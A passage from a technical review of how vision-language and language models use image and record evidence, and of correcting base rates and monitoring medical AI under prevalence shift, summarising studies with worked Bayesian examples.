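Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of withholding images from GPT-5.1. On all three benchmarks they tried, the model was less accurate when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without saying so. On one benchmark, it did better without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. They infer that when the prompt implies an image is present, the model reasons differently and picks up hidden patterns in the questions. That is a lot to conclude from one model, and the notice may simply have made its answers more cautious. But developers who look for questions that need no image by asking models to guess will probably miss some.

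Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. It would have removed 49% if the models had guessed independently at random among five options. On every remaining question, the text led all three models to a wrong answer. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. As with the redistributed photograph questions, the low score reflects both how strongly the text misleads the model and how well it reads images. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the remaining questions only for comparing those models with each other, and they do not claim that models never use images.

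### Whether a model can ignore the evidence and whether it does

High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark can be answered without them. A model could still use the images when it has them, just as a doctor who suspects pneumonia from a patient's history can change her mind after seeing the X-ray.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) demonstrated this with text in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The task is to decide whether a first sentence makes a second one true, false or neither. A model trained on the second sentence alone was right 70% of the time, and one trained on both was right 91% of the time. The first figure is 77% of the second, within the range that Asadi and colleagues found. Srikanth and Rudinger then chose cases in which the second sentence was likely to give the answer away, and rewrote the first so that the correct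 answer changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these cases wrong. The model trained on both was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth.

An answer can also stay the same when the model has given the evidence its full weight. If the history puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%, an X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises it to 97%, and one with a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to 67%. Pneumonia is the more probable answer in both cases. Only a ratio below 0.25 would change that, so evaluators should compare probabilities rather than just answers where they can.

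A model trained on complete inputs may also behave oddly on incomplete ones, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. A large audit by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gives examples. When they replaced every chest X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat, every answer that three vision-language models gave to questions about findings was "No". With no image, one of the three answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions. A classifier that receives only images reported disease in 77% of the noise images and 84% of the cat photographs. These outputs depended on how the evaluator removed the evidence, which a model's base rate would not.

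A large fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may be refusing to answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on 60 Italian exam questions with each image replaced by a blank picture. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% and three other models' accuracy by less than 10%. If refusals caused part of that difference, the difference overstates how much more GPT-4o relied on the images.

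### Swapping in another patient's image

Elazar and colleagues recommend replacing part of the input with the same part of another case, which keeps the input complete. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on partial inputs depended mainly on the data. As they added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its answers became more accurate but changed less often when part of the input was replaced.

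Lotfinia and colleagues' audit covered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They replaced the original image with one from a patient with the same status for the finding in question, and separately with one from a patient with the opposite status. They then counted how many of each system's correct answers changed.

| | Changed, opposite status | Changed, same status | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
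| Image-only classifier | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's difference uses only the cases that it answered under both swaps.)

The difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement images, which is also the denominator of the two-class prevalence formula. It is zero for any system that always gives the same answer, such as LLaVA-Med, which answered "Yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The first four systems responded to the finding, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the image no longer supported them.

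Accuracy had hidden these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% overall, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral, and 91.8% on a group of questions whose answer was always "Yes". On questions that required the image, the best vision-language model beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

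A swap replaces everything about the patient, including any shortcuts. An X-ray without a collapsed lung usually has no chest drain either, so a model that detected only the drain would do well on the swap test. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding and, for comparison, an equal area elsewhere. Gemma changed 29.8% of its correct answers when the marked area was hidden and 9.6% when the other area was. The image-only classifier, which had responded best to the swaps, changed only 6.3% and 2.8%. It may have used shortcuts or genuine signs of disease outside the marked area. A black rectangle is also an unusual input, so the blackout test has some of the same problem as missing images.

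### Pairs that differ in the decisive finding

The best test would use two ordinary images that are alike except for the finding that determines the answer. Both inputs would be complete, and a model that ignored the image could not answer correctly for both. The second version of the photograph benchmark moved toward this design by pairing each question with two similar pictures that had different answers.

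Gu and colleagues made a rough medical version from 40 questions by replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as reliance on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. The figures are also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would answer both versions of a question the same way, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it was right on both versions at least 35% of the time.

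A second X-ray of the same patient is a closer match. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) used such pairs for nearly all of their 3,199 cases and asked MedGemma-27B to answer 14 yes-or-no questions about each. They ran every swap with and without the radiologist's report on the original image. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials without the report and 4.3% with it.

If a report made one answer very probable, swapping the image would change fewer answers even if the model gave the image its full weight. The log-odds can separate this effect from a reduction in the image's weight. If the report and the image were independent evidence, swapping the image would move the log-odds by the same amount with or without the report. In a run with a slightly different prompt, the average movement was 2.31 without the report and 0.69 with it, or factors of about 10 and 2 in the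 odds. The report therefore reduced the weight the model gave the image.

Some reduction is reasonable, because a report already describes what the image shows. But this report described the image that had been replaced, and warning that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. With the report present, answers were also no more likely to change when the recorded finding differed between the two images than when it was the same. The recorded findings came from reports, so some may not match what was visible. The pairs were also not matched for X-ray angle or the time between the two images.

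### Probes, training and detectors

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs of ungrounded answers in two vision-language models. They reworded each question and recorded the answers with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model responded that it could not answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

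Ben-Levi and colleagues trained the probes on pairs of answers to reworded questions about the same image, one with each label, and tested them on separate labelled answers that did not have to be paired. Linear probes on one set of activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier that used only the words of the answer. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. These probes may partly detect the model's refusal, since the activations without the image come from the same run that determined the label. The labels also have the same problem as before, because a model that uses the image properly can give the same answer without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from an internal representation of a false image.

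Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on training. Standard training minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Write Q for the question, V for the image, A for the answer and H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, by

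H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose there are two possible answers and the image always shows which is right. Ignoring the image adds only 0.06 to the average loss if the question alone makes one answer 99% likely, but 0.69 if both answers are equally likely. The added loss is therefore small only when the text nearly determines the answer. In the ten types of data that Ahmed and colleagues used, having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points, so the argument applies much better to some types than to others. Their second point, which is more general, is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn to decline questions that come with them.

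Researchers trained models on each question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to the last three, the invalid images, was to refuse. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images that the models answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. In four runs on one model, the model wrongly refused 3.5% to 25% of valid images. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest to reject. In those four runs, the model answered 24% of them as if they were valid, compared with 0.4% of blank images.

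In one of their comparisons, the model's training included blank images but no wrong ones. The model always declined to answer when the image was blank, but it answered 92% of the questions that came with a wrong image. A model can therefore pass a blank-image test without checking whether the image fits the question.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and withhold its answer if a separate network detects too weak a match between question and image. They tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs, three quarters of which had a blank or wrong image. Without the detector, the models answered these invalid inputs as if they were valid, and such answers made up 57% to 75% of all inputs, where 75% is the maximum possible. The detector reduced this to 7.5% of all inputs, or one in ten of the invalid ones. Combining it with other signals, including the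 model's own judgement of whether the image was relevant, lowered the figure further, to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

These averages include easy cases, such as a medical question paired with a blank image or a street scene. When ReXVQA questions were paired with another patient's chest X-ray, the detector's main score had an AUC of 0.497, so it did no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from the wrong one.

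## Do language models have a base rate that can be corrected?

The replacement formula divides by the base rate in the model's training data. Developers can find this rate for an X-ray classifier by counting the training labels, but they can't do that for a general-purpose language model, which learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Textbooks, case reports and forum posts mention pneumonia, but they are not a sample of patients, so they don't provide a share of patients who have it. The model may still favour some answers before it gets any evidence, which amounts to a base rate, but someone would have to find a way to measure that tendency before correcting it.

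### Two substitutes for the training base rate

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed using the model's answer to an empty input as a substitute for the training base rate. The user asks the usual question but replaces the case with meaningless text such as "N/A". If that text carries no evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the output is the model's base rate. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 60% for an empty record and 80% for a patient's record. The odds are 1.5 and 4, so the patient's record has a likelihood ratio of 4/1.5, or about 2.7. At a hospital where 2% of patients have pneumonia, the corrected probability is about 5%.

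This works only if the model treats an empty record as uninformative. It may instead refuse to answer, or it may react to the oddness of the input, as some vision-language models did when evaluators replaced X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat.

The other substitute is the implicit prior, the model's average output over a set of unlabelled cases:

π_implicit(k) = (1/n) Σ_i P(k | x_i)

The cases x_1 to x_n come from a reference population, such as the patients on whom a hospital first tried the model. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) uses this average as the old base rate in expectation-maximisation (EM). It also adds 0.001 to the average for each class and rescales, so that a class the model never predicts does not get a prior of zero.

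A calibrated model's average output matches the true class shares, but Iqbal and colleagues point out that a correct average does not make the individual probabilities correct. In the earlier example, at the hospital where 30% of patients are ill, the correct outputs are 77% for the 15.5% of patients with the scan result and 21% for everyone else. A model that gave 20% to the first group and 32% to the second would also average 30%, although it lowers the probability of illness for patients with the scan result when it should raise it. If more patients fell ill, more would have the scan result, the model's average output would fall, and EM would estimate a lower prevalence.

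### A test with simulated shifts

Iqbal and colleagues tried both substitutes on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the user supplies. They mainly tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. They used five datasets: one each of financial news, social media posts that might be hate speech, and questions to sort by type, and two of requests to digital assistants. For each dataset, they drew 50 new sets of class frequencies, resampled the test data to match, and corrected Jev's outputs using EM with the implicit prior.

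The table gives calibration error in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and the share of those answers that are correct, calculated within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | Error before any shift | Effect of the correction under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27.9 | −1.8 |
| Financial news | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| Question types | 4.2 | −1.1 |
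| Home assistant requests | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| General assistant requests | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Only the first two effects were statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Both were also small compared with the remaining error. On hate speech, the correction reduced the average error under shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points, while calibrating Jev on labelled cases and then applying EM reduced it to 7.1. Most of the error did not come from the change in class frequencies.

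The implicit prior was far from the true class shares. Jev gave neutral financial news an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the items were neutral. Even so, EM did worse with the true shares than with the implicit prior, as Alexandari and colleagues had found with retinal images. The calibration error was 17.2 points with the true shares, 8.9 with the implicit prior and 10.7 for uncorrected outputs.

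Empty-input calibration did much worse on these two datasets. It raised Jev's error on financial news from 10.7 to 47.2 points and made the classifications of all five untrained models less accurate. On the other datasets it usually made little difference, and for some models it gave slightly better calibration than EM. The method is a particular problem for Jev because Jev often returns probabilities of exactly zero. The correction divides by the outputs for empty inputs, and the resulting weights for different options varied by a factor of up to a million. Zeros also limit every other correction in this family, because changing the base rate can't raise a probability of zero. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases.

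The results are averages over many shifts, but a hospital faces one at a time. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of answers before the shift. On average, a shift raised the error rate among accepted answers by at most 2.3 points for any model, but a single shift raised Jev's error rate by up to 22 points on hate speech.

An implicit prior can also change when a vendor updates the model. Nimble-9B, one of the open models, differs from its parent, Qwen3.5-9B, only in a small set of added weights trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Nimble-9B called 285 of 565 neutral financial sentences positive, while its parent called 159 positive. A hospital would therefore have to estimate the implicit prior again after each update. It would probably have to do the same after each change to the prompt, since the prompt format alone changed another model's performance on this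 dataset by nearly ten points.

None of the data were medical, and every shift again came from resampling, which favours prior correction.

### Estimates before and after a test

In medicine, one can also ask a model directly for the probability of disease before and after a test result. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five short cases 100 times each and compared its answers with reference values and the answers of 553 clinicians. The table shows three of the cases. The last two rows give the likelihood ratio that each pair of estimates implies, calculated by dividing the odds after a positive result by the odds before it.

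| | Pneumonia | Breast cancer | Cardiac ischaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test, reference | 25–42% | 0.2–0.3% | 1–4% |
| Before the test, GPT-4 median | 72% | 1% | 3% |
| After a positive test, reference | 46–65% | 3–9% | 2–11% |
| After a positive test, GPT-4 median | 95% | 8% | 69% |
| Implied likelihood ratio, reference | 2.6 | 15–33 | 2–3 |
| Implied likelihood ratio, GPT-4 | 7 | 9 | 72 |

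GPT-4 made a different mistake in each case. For cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, its starting estimate was right, and the whole error came from giving the test far too much weight. For breast cancer, its starting probability was too high and its likelihood ratio too low, but the two errors cancelled out and the final estimate was right. A new base rate would have helped much only in the pneumonia case. Replacing GPT-4's starting estimate of 72% with 33% lowers its final estimate from 95% to 78%, which is still too high. These calculations are rough because they compare medians, but they show why correcting the base rate can leave most of an error in place, or expose one that the wrong base rate had cancelled out.

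The clinicians' medians were equal to or higher than GPT-4's in all three cases, both before and after the test. In a fourth case, the question described a urinary tract infection, but the patient only had bacteria in the urine, without symptoms. GPT-4 gave a probability of 90% after a positive test, although the correct value was at most 8%. In the fifth, a purely statistical question about a hypothetical test, GPT-4 correctly answered 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%. GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule, but it often lacked the right numbers for real tests.

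Two open models did much worse with hospital records. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether each of 660 patients had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The true shares were 43%, 16% and 11%, but every probability calculated from the models' scores for "yes" and "no" lay between 32.3% and 33.7%. The average AUC was 0.50, or 0.51 when the team asked the models for a percentage in words. The implicit prior would be about 33% for all three conditions, and correcting it would only replace one nearly constant forecast with another.

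The models had nevertheless retained some evidence about the patients that their answers did not reflect. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal representations of the records, and for sepsis it did nearly as well as one trained on the records themselves. Training this classifier required labelled patient records, however, which a base-rate correction is supposed to make unnecessary.

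Vitali and Banaji (2026) report a more favourable result in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models gave a prior, the relevant likelihoods and a final probability. The final probability was close to what Bayes' rule gives from the other numbers. But in at least 99% of the trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. The likelihood ratio is then infinite and the answer is 100% whatever the prior, so the task is a weak test of whether the models give a prior the right weight. The order of the questions also affected the answers, which should not happen under Bayes' rule. Claude's final probability was always 100% when it gave the likelihoods first,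 but had a median of 95% when it gave the prior first.

### How far word counts explain diagnoses

If a language model has a base rate for each disease, an obvious source is how often its training text mentions them. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how well one can answer exam questions from such counts alone. They used 719 questions from American medical licensing exams, each with five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o extracted five findings from each question without seeing the options. A program then counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a model's training text, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each finding. The score for diagnosis d was

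score(d) = log count(d) + Σ_i log [count(d near finding i) / count(d)]

This is Bayes' rule with the findings treated as independent. The first term is the base rate, and the sum is the case evidence.

| | Word counts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma text and OLMo 7B, the model trained on it | 46.7% | 44.1% |
| RedPajama text and LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% |

(RedPajama is an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, so the second match is approximate.)

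The 46.7% score is about 27 points above the 20% expected from guessing, but that gap can't be attributed to base rates alone because the score also includes the findings. In one question about a woman with double vision and drooping eyelids, the word counts correctly pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis ranked below polymyositis, although the text mentioned amyotrophic lateral sclerosis nearly six times as often.

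Similar accuracy doesn't mean that OLMo performs the same calculation as the word-count method. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Jia and colleagues call this only a mild correlation. OLMo was right on 53% of the questions that the word counts got right and 36% of those they got wrong. Corpus frequencies therefore predict some of OLMo's successes, but they aren't enough to work out its base rate for a particular disease.

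Even for the counting method, where the base rate is an explicit term in the formula, replacing the base rate would not give reliable probabilities. The method gave its top diagnosis a probability above 99% on about a quarter of the questions and was right on 59% of those. It treats findings as independent, but findings such as muscle weakness and difficulty climbing stairs tend to occur together, so it counts much of the same evidence twice. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that OLMo and LLaMA 65B are far from the strongest models, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

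### Stating the prior in the prompt

A hospital could instead describe its patient population to the model and let the model adjust. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written descriptions of 322 quiz cases from a radiology journal. For each case, the model gave one main diagnosis and two alternatives.

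| | Main diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Told that it was a quiz in which rare diseases are likely | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Told that the patient was in a primary care clinic | 52.8% | 59.9% |

The quiz information significantly improved the list of three but not the main diagnosis. The fall in the last row is less of a failure than it looks, because the statement about primary care was false and a doctor who believed it would also have favoured common diseases. The model's answers moved in the right direction given the context, but the prompt gave no numbers, so nobody can calculate how far they should have moved.

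In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the numerical probability that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The model answered at up to four points in the first day. Prompts after the first also contained an earlier assessment.

One experiment kept the record fixed and changed only the earlier risk in the prompt. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26 points. The effect was similar, at 24 points, when the question was whether the patient would need drugs to support blood pressure. Another experiment kept the earlier assessment fixed and changed the breathing measurements. Strong signs of worsening, including 14 more breaths a minute and a 7-point drop in oxygen saturation, raised the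 estimate by 45 points from its earlier value, while an improvement of the same size lowered it by 26 points.

One 26 is the gap between two estimates for the same record, and the other is a change from an earlier estimate, so the two are not comparable. The evidence figure comparable to that gap is the 71-point difference between the worsening and improving versions of the same patient. The model therefore responded to both the earlier risk and the evidence, but more to the evidence, at least when the patient changed this much.

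How much the earlier risk should have mattered depends on what it represents. If 10% and 90% were base rates for two groups of patients, the prior odds would differ by a factor of 81. The estimate should then move by 80 points if the record is uninformative, and by 52 points if the record has a likelihood ratio of 8. A movement of 26 points would be correct only if the likelihood ratio were about 25, or 1/25. By that standard, the model gave the earlier risk too little weight.

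But the prompt presented the number as an earlier assessment of the same patient. The current record summarised the previous 24 hours, and the last assessment took place 24 hours after admission, so the record already covered everything an earlier assessment could have been based on. A careful reader would give the old number almost no weight, since using it would count the same evidence twice. By this second standard, 26 points is far too much. Giving the number some weight is still defensible, because the prompt left the reasons for the earlier assessment blank, and a real 90% might reflect something a colleague saw at the bedside. A test of how a model uses a base rate would have to state the share of patients in the unit who need a ventilator, vary it, and check whether every patient's log-odds move by the constant from Bayes' rule.

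Zeng and Zhang also report that misleading earlier risks raised the average error by 0.26 compared with helpful ones. This is the same finding in another form, because for a yes-or-no outcome the difference in error between the two prompts must equal the difference between the two estimates. Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong reduced that assessment's effect on the estimate by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error.

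Qwen3-8B was also a poor predictor, with an AUC of about 0.54. Matching patients who later needed a ventilator with others of similar age and the same sex and unit made the task harder, but the result still shows that a model can respond strongly to evidence without its predictions improving much. Seven other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also made larger errors on average when they saw their earlier assessments. The experiments that varied the risk and the evidence separately used only Qwen3-8B.

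*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence of a different kind on stronger models. Across 17 models, it reports errors in the written reasoning in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. Anchoring, or holding on to an early impression, was the most common cognitive bias. The share of evaluations with any error was 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7% for the weakest model. Low error rates don't rule out the effect that Zeng and Zhang measured, because a written argument for a 60% risk can look sound even if a different number in the prompt would have changed the model's estimate to 35%.

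### Keeping base rates outside the language model

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by calculating probabilities outside the language model. In its system, MoBayes, the language model only phrases questions and converts the patient's replies into findings. A separate program holds a table with the base rate of each disease and the probability of each finding in patients with that disease. The program applies Bayes' rule after every reply and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. A hospital can enter its own base rates in the table without changing the language model or estimating an old prior.

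One experiment tested the effect of changing the base rates, using 50 simulated patients and 49 possible diseases. In the original table of base rates, the most common disease was about 200 times as frequent as the rarest.

| | Patients | Correct with original base rates | Correct with equal base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 17 | 76% | 65% |
| Rare diseases | 13 | 62% | 77% |
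| All | 50 | 70% | 70% |

The changes are in a plausible direction for rare diseases, but each of the two differences is only two patients. The same system, it appears, scored 78% with the original base rates in the main comparison, a difference of four patients, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the base rates. Kesmen and colleagues attribute the unchanged total to the system's rule of asking at least 12 questions, after which the evidence usually outweighs the prior. Base rates would matter more in a short consultation or for diseases with similar symptoms.

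The same paper tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as doctors that ask their own questions and make their own diagnoses. Both were right for 60% of the 50 patients, compared with 78% for MoBayes, which used the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The paper's accuracy figures don't support its argument that models such as GPT-5.4 do badly on rare diseases because they inherit a bias towards common ones from their training text. GPT-5.4's main diagnosis was right for 55% of patients with common diseases and 54% of those with rare ones, while MoBayes fell from 90% to 69%. The claimed decline for GPT-5.4 appears in a score that combines accuracy with how often the model commits to a diagnosis, and even on that score GPT-5.4 did best on diseases of medium frequency.

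MoBayes also had an information advantage, because its table came from about a million training records of the same simulated population. In a test where the table and the new patients both came from GPT-5.4's own estimates instead, GPT-5.4 alone was right for 72% of patients and MoBayes for 70%. GPT-5.4's combined score in this test was 75 for rare diseases and 95 for common ones. That alone doesn't show a faulty base rate, because a doctor with correct base rates would also miss rare diseases more often than common ones with similar symptoms.

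Keeping the base rate in a separate table makes it easy to replace, but the likelihoods used with it must still fit the hospital's patients, and the language model can still supply false evidence. In 41 of the 83 wrong diagnoses that researchers examined across six versions of MoBayes, the conversation had produced more than two findings that were not in the patient's profile.

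## What monitoring a deployed system can establish

Each observation of a deployed model rules out only some explanations for a change. The observations in the first two rows of the table below require no diagnoses, the next three require them, and the last requires an experiment on the model.

| Observation | Explanation that survives | What remains ambiguous | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs have changed, but image features match after an adjustment for prevalence | Prevalence has changed | Another condition that looks like the disease would give the same result | Confirm the diagnoses of a random sample of flagged patients, then replace the base rate |
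| Features still differ after the adjustment | The equipment, the mix of patients or the severity of disease has changed | Prevalence may have changed too | Leave the base rate alone, check scanner and referral records, and collect diagnoses |
| Local calibration slope near 1 | Every log-odds is off by about the same amount | The cause may be prevalence or a scanner that raises every score | Compare the intercept with the known change in prevalence, and check the AUC |
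| Slope far from 1 | The model gives the evidence the wrong weight, or the labels contain errors | The model may have had the same fault at its home hospital | Audit some labels, look up the home slope, then refit slope and intercept |
| AUC falls within one site | Something other than the base rate has changed | Harder cases, worse images, different labels or a shortcut that no longer works | Compare patient groups, then retrain or withdraw the model |
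| Outputs stay the same when evaluators swap in another patient's evidence | The model ignores that evidence | Another part of the input may have settled the answer | Compare probabilities, using pairs of patients with opposite findings |

Recalibration cannot repair a fall in AUC within a site, because a new slope or intercept leaves the order of the patients unchanged.

### Which diagnoses to collect

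*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* separates the question of whether the data have changed from the question of whether the model performs worse. For the second, it recommends an alarm only when performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital sets in advance. This test always needs true labels, and the paper lists their scarcity as an open problem at every stage of monitoring. One remedy is to replace true labels with proxies, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of an outcome at 90 days. Proxies can become less reliable over time, so a new billing practice could be mistaken for a change in disease.

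Another remedy is to choose which patients to follow up. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 114, of whom 16 are ill, and misses 4 ill patients among the other 886. Following up 50 flagged patients gives a rough estimate of what fraction of flagged patients are ill, but a hospital has to examine about 220 unflagged patients to find one missed case. It will therefore usually notice extra false alarms long before a fall in sensitivity.

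### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A significance level of 5% means that a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a hospital tests each month's new data at this level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing all the data so far at each check raises the chance less, because successive tests share data. Even so, ten checks raise it from 5% to about 19%, and a hospital that keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm. A hospital that runs 20 separate monthly monitors for different wards, scanners and diseases should expect about 12 false alarms a year.

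Dividing the significance level by the number of checks limits the overall chance of a false alarm, but the hospital must know that number in advance, and each test becomes less sensitive.

### Confirming a correction as outcomes arrive

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, describes a test that remains valid however often one looks at it. It is for someone who already has a correction in mind, for instance from a published prevalence figure, and wants to know whether the first few outcomes support it. After each confirmed outcome, the hospital divides the probability that the corrected model gave to that outcome by the probability that the uncorrected model gave to it. It multiplies these ratios together:

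M_t = Π_i P_corrected(y_i | x_i) / P_uncorrected(y_i | x_i)

The hospital accepts the correction if the product ever exceeds 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate it will tolerate. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

The guarantee works like a limit on winnings from fair bets. If the uncorrected probabilities are right, each ratio averages exactly 1, like the return on a fair bet. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding more than 20 euros, no matter when they decide to stop.

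In the two-hospital example, a model trained where 30% of patients were ill moves to a hospital where the staff believe that 2% are. These are the possible ratios:

| | Patient turns out healthy | Patient turns out ill |
|---|---|---|
| With the scan result | 0.86 / 0.23 = 3.8 | 0.14 / 0.77 = 0.18 |
| Without it | 0.987 / 0.787 = 1.25 | 0.013 / 0.213 = 0.06 |

Suppose the first nine patients are all healthy and only the sixth has the scan result. The product is 3.1 after five patients, rises to 11.8 with the sixth, and reaches 23.4 with the ninth, which is past the bound of 20. An ill patient without the scan result would have cut the product to 6% of its value, and it would take 13 healthy patients without the scan result to reverse that drop. Before it has any outcomes, the hospital can calculate how many patients it is likely to need. If 2% is right, the logarithm of the product grows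 by an average of 0.23 per patient, so it should reach log 20 after about 13 patients.

Acceptance shows that the corrected outputs predict better than the uncorrected ones, not that the new base rate is right. If 10% of patients were ill, the product would still tend to grow, and the hospital would accept the 2% correction after roughly 180 patients and then underestimate the number of ill patients about fourfold. The hospital can guard against this by using the same method to test the 2% correction against one for 10%, which would take about 40 patients. Acceptance also does not show that a change in prevalence caused the error, because a downward correction would also improve predictions if the scanner raised every score.

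Choi tested the method only on simulated regressions, in which the outcome is a number instead of a diagnosis. When the uncorrected model was right, the test gave a false alarm in 3.25% of 2,000 runs, each with up to 200 outcomes. When the correction was right, the test accepted it within 50 outcomes in 96.3% of runs, compared with 99.3% for a conventional test, which can be run only once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. The correction must be chosen without seeing the test outcomes, which can be an advantage when there are few of them. With ten outcomes, the true correction had an average log loss of 1.586, compared with 1.652 for a correction estimated from those ten and 1.794 for no correction.

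The test's main weakness is that its guarantee requires a calibrated model. The false alarm rate rose to 36% when the simulated model assumed half the true variance, and to 91% when it assumed a quarter. Overconfidence is common in diagnostic models, so a hospital should use this test only after someone has recalibrated the model on data from its original setting. The simulations also generated the shifted outcomes from the corrected model, so they don't show how often the test would accept a prevalence correction when something else had changed.

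### Monitoring at seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried monitoring without labels on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model used 91 variables, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect a shift, they used a test of the distance between two samples to compare the model's outputs for earlier and new patients.

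| Change | Detected | Reported effect on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model from community hospitals used at academic ones | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| Model from academic hospitals used at community ones | No | The model transferred |
| Different number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | Down 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Different number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | Down 0.16 for digestive diseases |
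| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | None given |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020 | None given for the unchanged model |

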